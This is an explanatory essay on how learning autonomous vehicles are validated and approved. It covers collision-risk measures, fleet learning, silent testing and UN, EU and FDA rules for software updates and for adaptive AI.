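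The measures can also give conflicting results for the same scene. In the example with a 40-metre gap, the following driver needs to brake only gently, at 1.25 m/s², to avoid a collision, provided the front car holds its speed. But the stopping-distance rule in Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard requires 46 metres if both cars can brake at 8 m/s² and the brakes take half a second to act, so the guard would already intervene. The rule allows for the front car braking as hard as it can, which usually will not happen. A developer has to decide how much of this caution to build in, and a monitor that brakes too readily endangers whoever is behind.

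### Combining probability and severity

A single prediction is not enough to judge whether a situation is dangerous. For example, an autonomous vehicle and an oncoming car may be 100 metres apart on a country road, each travelling at 25 m/s in its own lane. If both keep to their lanes, they will pass safely in two seconds, so a prediction that only extends their present paths shows no danger. But the other driver might be looking at a phone and drift across the line. Since the autonomous vehicle can neither ignore that possibility nor brake for every oncoming car, it needs an estimate of how likely the drift is.

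A stochastic method predicts many possible positions for each vehicle, assigns each position a probability, and adds up the cases in which the vehicles overlap. Wachenfeld and Winner think that methods that make a single prediction are suitable for judging a manoeuvre after it is over, but unreliable for predicting more than about a second ahead.

Risk depends on the severity of an accident as well as its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of a head-on crash carries the same risk as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a scraped mirror if the crash counts as a thousand times worse. When Wachenfeld and Winner wrote, they found no validated method that determined both together. Detailed crash simulations took too long to run in a moving car. A method that learned from such simulations could estimate severity within milliseconds, but its formulas had no physical meaning that an engineer could check.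 The available methods also left out factors such as weather and sensor errors.

*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by defining risk as the expected severity of a collision, calculated by multiplying the severity of each possible collision by its probability and adding up the results. It represents each vehicle as a row of overlapping circles, so that the calculation accounts for whether the door or the bumper is hit. The circles cover slightly more than the real vehicle, so the method overestimates the probability of a collision. The calculation is fast enough for a car to use while planning its path.

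That answers the complaint that nobody had combined probability and severity, but not the one about validation. Tolksdorf and colleagues demonstrate the method on five computed encounters in which the vehicles pass through each other at constant speed, and they chose the severity weights themselves. Their severity formula is also questionable. When two cars collide and stick together, the energy that goes into the damage depends on the square of the closing speed. The formula uses the difference between the squares of the two speeds for a rear-end collision and their sum for a head-on collision. Before weighting, it gives 500 for a car at 30 m/s hitting one at 20 m/s from behind, and 450 for two cars of the same weight meeting head-on at 15 m/s each. The squares of the closing speeds are 100 and 900. The weights can correct this only for particular speeds.

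Other recent proposals serve narrower purposes. *CCFM* (2026) combines collision frequency and impact speed into a score, but uses it to compare simulated test scenarios after the crashes have happened. Trapp suggests letting the car classify hazards, which engineers normally do during design. Engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt and how well those involved could control it. In Trapp's example, unintended acceleration could cause worse injuries on a motorway than at a pedestrian crossing, but it gets a lower overall rating on the motorway because it is easier to control there. A driver provides most of that control, so an autonomous vehicle would need different ratings.

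A car can already use estimates like these to choose the less risky of two manoeuvres, because an error that affects both equally does not change the choice. Approving a change the car has learned is harder, because it depends on whether the absolute risk is low enough, so someone has to compare the estimates with what happens in real crashes.

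## Learning from the fleet and approving each new version

Wachenfeld and Winner also describe a way for cars to learn from the road as part of servicing, without changing their own software. Cars record their trips, and the manufacturer downloads the recordings in a workshop or wirelessly. Engineers then retrain the software, test it, and install the new version only after they have established that it is safe.

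A car that joins motorways too slowly would keep doing so until the next version arrived, but the engineers can test the change on large computers for as long as they need. The recordings also leave the car and show passers-by as well as passengers. Wachenfeld and Winner consider data protection as important here as road safety.

### One lesson for every car

A manufacturer can copy a trained model to every car of the same type, whereas an experienced driver cannot transfer that experience to a novice. Wachenfeld and Winner call this one of the main advantages of machine learning over human learning. Copying also spreads errors. If a model misjudges a situation that a car meets once in ten years, a fleet of a million cars would meet that situation about 270 times a day. The manufacturer would discover the error quickly, but perhaps only after many accidents.

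Cars can learn together in two ways. In swarm learning, many simple machines jointly produce useful behaviour, as ants do. In the other approach, each car has full learning software and shares what it finds with the others. Since wireless connections are too slow for all the raw sensor data, the cars would send processed data or learned models. Cars with the same software can use each other's models directly if nobody has tampered with them on the way. Cars from different manufacturers may represent what they have learned in different ways, and one manufacturer may not know how another's cars learned it.

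The cars can learn collectively by sending what they learn to the manufacturer, which tests one new model for all of them, so they do not need to change each other while driving.

### A million cars and 55 days

A large fleet also gathers evidence quickly, but only after release. The million identical cars in the earlier calculation would cover the 2.1 billion kilometres in about 55 days. Even if the new version were twice as safe as ordinary traffic, the fleet would have about five fatal accidents in that time. A manufacturer that released a new version every month would replace each one before the proof was complete.

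The new version could go first to a small part of the fleet. Ten thousand cars would drive about 5.4 million kilometres in two weeks. If the new version were ten times as dangerous as ordinary traffic, they would still have a 77% chance of finishing without a fatal accident. Such a trial can reveal frequent faults, such as needless braking, but it provides little evidence about rare and deadly ones. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence from real traffic before the new software controls any car.

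### Testing software without letting it drive

In 2015, Wachenfeld and Winner proposed a method for this called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation. It is a form of silent testing. A person or an older automated system drives the real car, while the new software receives the same sensor readings and drives a virtual car.

The virtual car soon gets ahead of the real one or falls behind it. Suppose a driver follows a lorry at 25 m/s, 40 metres back, and the new software would have driven at 27 m/s. After five seconds the virtual car is 10 metres ahead of the real one and only 30 metres behind the lorry. The sensors still measure distances from the real car, so the test program has to convert them to the virtual car's position. Wang (2021) worked out this conversion in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, a doctoral thesis that Winner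 refereed. Wang also set how long each virtual car should run and how often a new one should start. A short run keeps the virtual car close to the real one, but can end the test before the consequences of a bad decision appear.

Storing everything would take too much memory, so Wang developed a ring buffer, which continually overwrites old recordings with new ones, and triggers based on an index of how critical the situation is. When a situation is critical enough, the system can keep the recording for engineers to examine.

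Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, tried the method on two simulated cases and one from real traffic. They found that it could assess the software during the drive and discover critical situations. Three cases show that the method works in principle, but not how many dangerous situations it would miss. The researchers expect testing to go faster with customers' cars, which are on the road anyway. A million of them could gather 2.1 billion silent kilometres in the same 55 days, without exposing anybody to the new software's mistakes.

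Those kilometres are not equivalent to ordinary test kilometres, because other road users react only to the real car. Suppose the new software would pull out of a slip road into a narrow gap. The real car waits, so the driver on the motorway has no reason to brake and closes the gap. The test may then record a collision that this driver would have avoided. The test can also miss a collision. If the software would brake for no reason, the test does not show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time.

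Silent testing therefore works best where other road users' reactions matter least, such as checking whether the software notices a pedestrian or predicts a cyclist's path. It is weaker for merging and negotiating junctions. Software running silently also causes no real accidents, so the manufacturer cannot put its results directly into the Poisson formula and must rely on measures of critical situations instead.

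### What the vehicle rules require

UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum that writes international vehicle regulations. Its Regulation 156 on software updates entered into force on 22 January 2021 and requires manufacturers to operate a certified system for managing updates. According to the software firm itemis, the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects the existing type approval or requires an extension. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the purpose as continued compliance, cybersecurity and safety in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

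Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, gives an example from the steering rules. The approved software has the identification number 0023. The manufacturer develops a new version that affects compliance, submits new documents, and receives an extended approval for number 0024. It then tells the authorities that cars already on the road may have this version, and installs it on them. An inspector can later read the number and check that the software is authorised. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a newer series of amendments makes such numbers mandatory for updates after registration.

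This procedure suits learning through servicing, but not learning in the individual car. UNECE defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version. If a car adjusted its own neural network overnight, there would be no package and no new number, and an inspector could read the same number, 0024, on two cars that drove differently. The definition also includes changes to configuration parameters, but if the adjusted weights counted as such, the manufacturer would have to assess every adjustment.

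During a 2021 discussion of Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), the parts suppliers' expert named continuous learning in individual vehicles, as distinct from the fleet, as an issue for regulators. A year later, the carmakers' expert agreed that new versions of AI software relevant to type approval need approval before deployment, according to the minutes on FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, went further. Its slides by Krid (2021) include the line "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed" and a request for a way to check throughout a car's life that its AI software is valid.

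In June 2024, the UN forum adopted general guidance, UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). It recommends validating AI systems before deployment and resuming certification after significant changes. By that standard, a car should not adopt an unexamined change to its driving. But the guidance is not binding. Its drafters first called it a resolution, then changed the title because they thought the text was not mature enough, and Canada and the European Commission saw no need for the forum even to endorse it.

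In June 2026 the forum adopted Draft Regulation 185, which deals specifically with automated driving, and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, for countries that belong to a different vehicle agreement. According to minutes on UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the approach relies less on strict pass/fail tests than on a safety case, monitoring in service and the manufacturer's safety management. That management must cover the system's whole life, and auditors examine it. The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

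The lawyers Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) write in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the framework assumes vehicles will not change their driving in real time through onboard learning. In their heading, they call this a prohibition, which would make a car that learns this way unlawful rather than just outside what the rules were designed to assess. In either case, a manufacturer would have no way to get the car approved.

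Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified states of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a timeline of roughly one month for the new rules, which fits the parallel regulation but not Regulation 185.

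| UN text | Status in December 2026 | When the software changes | Learning in an individual car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 156 | In force and binding on countries that apply it | The manufacturer assesses each update and seeks an extended approval if necessary | No procedure for it |
| 2024 considerations | Adopted as guidance, not binding | Certification resumes after a significant change to a certified function | Conflicts with validation before deployment |
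| Draft Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | The manufacturer maintains an update process and its safety management | Assumed absent |

The regulation will bind the countries that apply it under the older agreement, whose members include Japan and South Korea. The EU is expected to make it a condition of sale. Canada, China and the United States belong to the other agreement and have to write the parallel text into their own law before it is binding. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority approves each new version beforehand. The US road safety agency is collecting comments on voluntary guidance until July 2027.

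### Watching the cars after release

Under the new framework, manufacturers must now keep producing evidence after approval. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the permitted conditions among the events to be reported. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. The vehicle must store relevant data, and somebody must be able to shut down its automated driving remotely. The European Union's rules for automated driving already specify what data from use manufacturers must report to approval authorities.

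Annual figures arrive too late to judge a version that was on the road for a month, so regulators are also looking for earlier signs of danger. Researchers tested several such signs on American recordings of everyday driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the results, which the European Commission presented in October 2026. A randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3% of the time when judged by the distance to the vehicle ahead, and 83.2% of the time when judged by time to collision. Chance alone would give 50%.

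That helps find recordings worth examining, but normal driving is so much more common than crashes that even a good indicator will raise many false alarms. The drivers were also human. An automated car might keep larger gaps and still fail to see a pedestrian, so a better score for a new version would not prove that it had fewer accidents.

The rules for updates are unfinished too. The UN working group's list for its next phase includes "software parameter adaptation", end-to-end AI, and thresholds for system updates. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. A separate UN group is preparing a document on AI in vehicles for June 2027. According to the UNECE proposal to set up that group, approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop safety-critical AI. In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested auditing the manufacturer's whole process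 for data, training, testing and change control, partly to avoid requiring a new approval for every model update. This would speed up improvements, but authorities would have to trust the process to catch a bad version they had not examined themselves.

### The cost of waiting

Every month of testing also delays a safer version. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made an early form of this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They simulated hundreds of possible futures, with different assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Over the long run, waiting never saved a significant number of lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

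The argument requires that cars improve faster because they are in use and that the first ones really are 10% safer. The approval trap makes the second condition very hard to establish. By the Poisson formula, a car with a 10% lower rate of fatal accidents would need about 57 billion test kilometres for a 50% chance of being shown to be no worse than ordinary traffic. A million cars would need four years to drive that far. Regulators would have to allow the cars on weaker evidence, and some might turn out to be more dangerous than human drivers.

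Kalra and Groves wrote about when to allow autonomous cars on the road at all, and their argument does not require any car to learn by itself. Most of the benefit remains if the fleet supplies data and manufacturers install tested versions. The remaining drawback is the delay between learning something from the fleet and releasing a version that uses it.

Suppose a million cars are twice as safe as ordinary traffic and therefore have about 33 fatal accidents a year, and a new version would prevent 10% of them. Delaying its release for three months of testing would lead to about 0.8 extra fatal accidents. If the new version were instead twice as dangerous as the old one, and the manufacturer took a month to notice, releasing it untested would cause 2.8 extra fatal accidents. On these figures, the delay is worthwhile only if more than 30% of untested versions are that bad and testing catches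 them. If a bad version is ten times as dangerous, the threshold falls to about 3%.

Long tests are therefore not always safer, especially for small and well-understood improvements. The calculation supports quicker testing during development, but not untested changes made by the car itself. Learning in the car would still have an advantage where even a day's delay is too long, as with the police officer's unfamiliar gesture.

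Several researchers have proposed certification in stages. Alex John London and David Danks suggested a system modelled on drug approval, in which a vehicle moves from simulation to closely watched use and then to wider use. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, by Georgios Bakirtzis, Steven Carr, Danks and Ufuk Topcu, proposes that regulators approve particular uses in particular settings and revise those approvals as evidence accumulates. A car might start on dry city streets in daylight and later gain permission for rain. Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the gaps* likewise proposes criteria for deployment and continuous assurance, to keep the remaining risk acceptable while reducing uncertainty about it.

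Wachenfeld's proposal to limit the cars' use at first and adjust the limits later follows the same reasoning. These schemes can reduce the drawbacks of waiting because useful service begins before the evidence is complete. But evidence from dry streets supports allowing the cars to drive in rain only if the software is still substantially the same. Staged certification therefore has to deal with changes to the system separately from expansions of the permitted use.

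### Approving changes in advance

Outside road traffic, legislators have created ways to approve some future changes together with the original product. After a substantial modification to a high-risk system, the EU's AI Act normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs.

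An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the exception will not directly help carmakers, because the Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to the EU's type-approval law.

In the United States, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority in December 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. The FDA finalised its non-binding guidance for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

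For a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a separate test set. If the retrained program finds only 93%, the manufacturer may not install it under the plan. The guidance also allows for changes that software makes automatically and for changes that differ between hospitals or patients. The UN framework for automated driving assumes that such changes will not happen.

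Both rules resemble the bounded adaptation that Wachenfeld and Winner accept for gearboxes, because someone must define the permitted changes beforehand. But a gearbox's developers can test every setting before release. The FDA can approve a procedure for producing and testing a model that does not exist yet. Much of the assurance therefore depends on the test the new model will have to pass. The AI Act's exception requires the provider to determine the changes and their effect on performance, but not to test every possible result.

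This approach can suit other adaptive AI if the developer can state in advance which changes are acceptable and has a reliable test for them. For software that reads medical scans, the test can be a set of scans with known diagnoses, and a doctor may also notice a wrong result before treating the patient. A new version of driving software changes how other people behave around the car, so old recordings cannot fully test it. A plan for an autonomous vehicle might allow retraining if the new version had no more critical situations than the old one in silent testing and simulation. An authority could approve that plan only if it had good reason to believe that fewer critical situations meant fewer people hurt.
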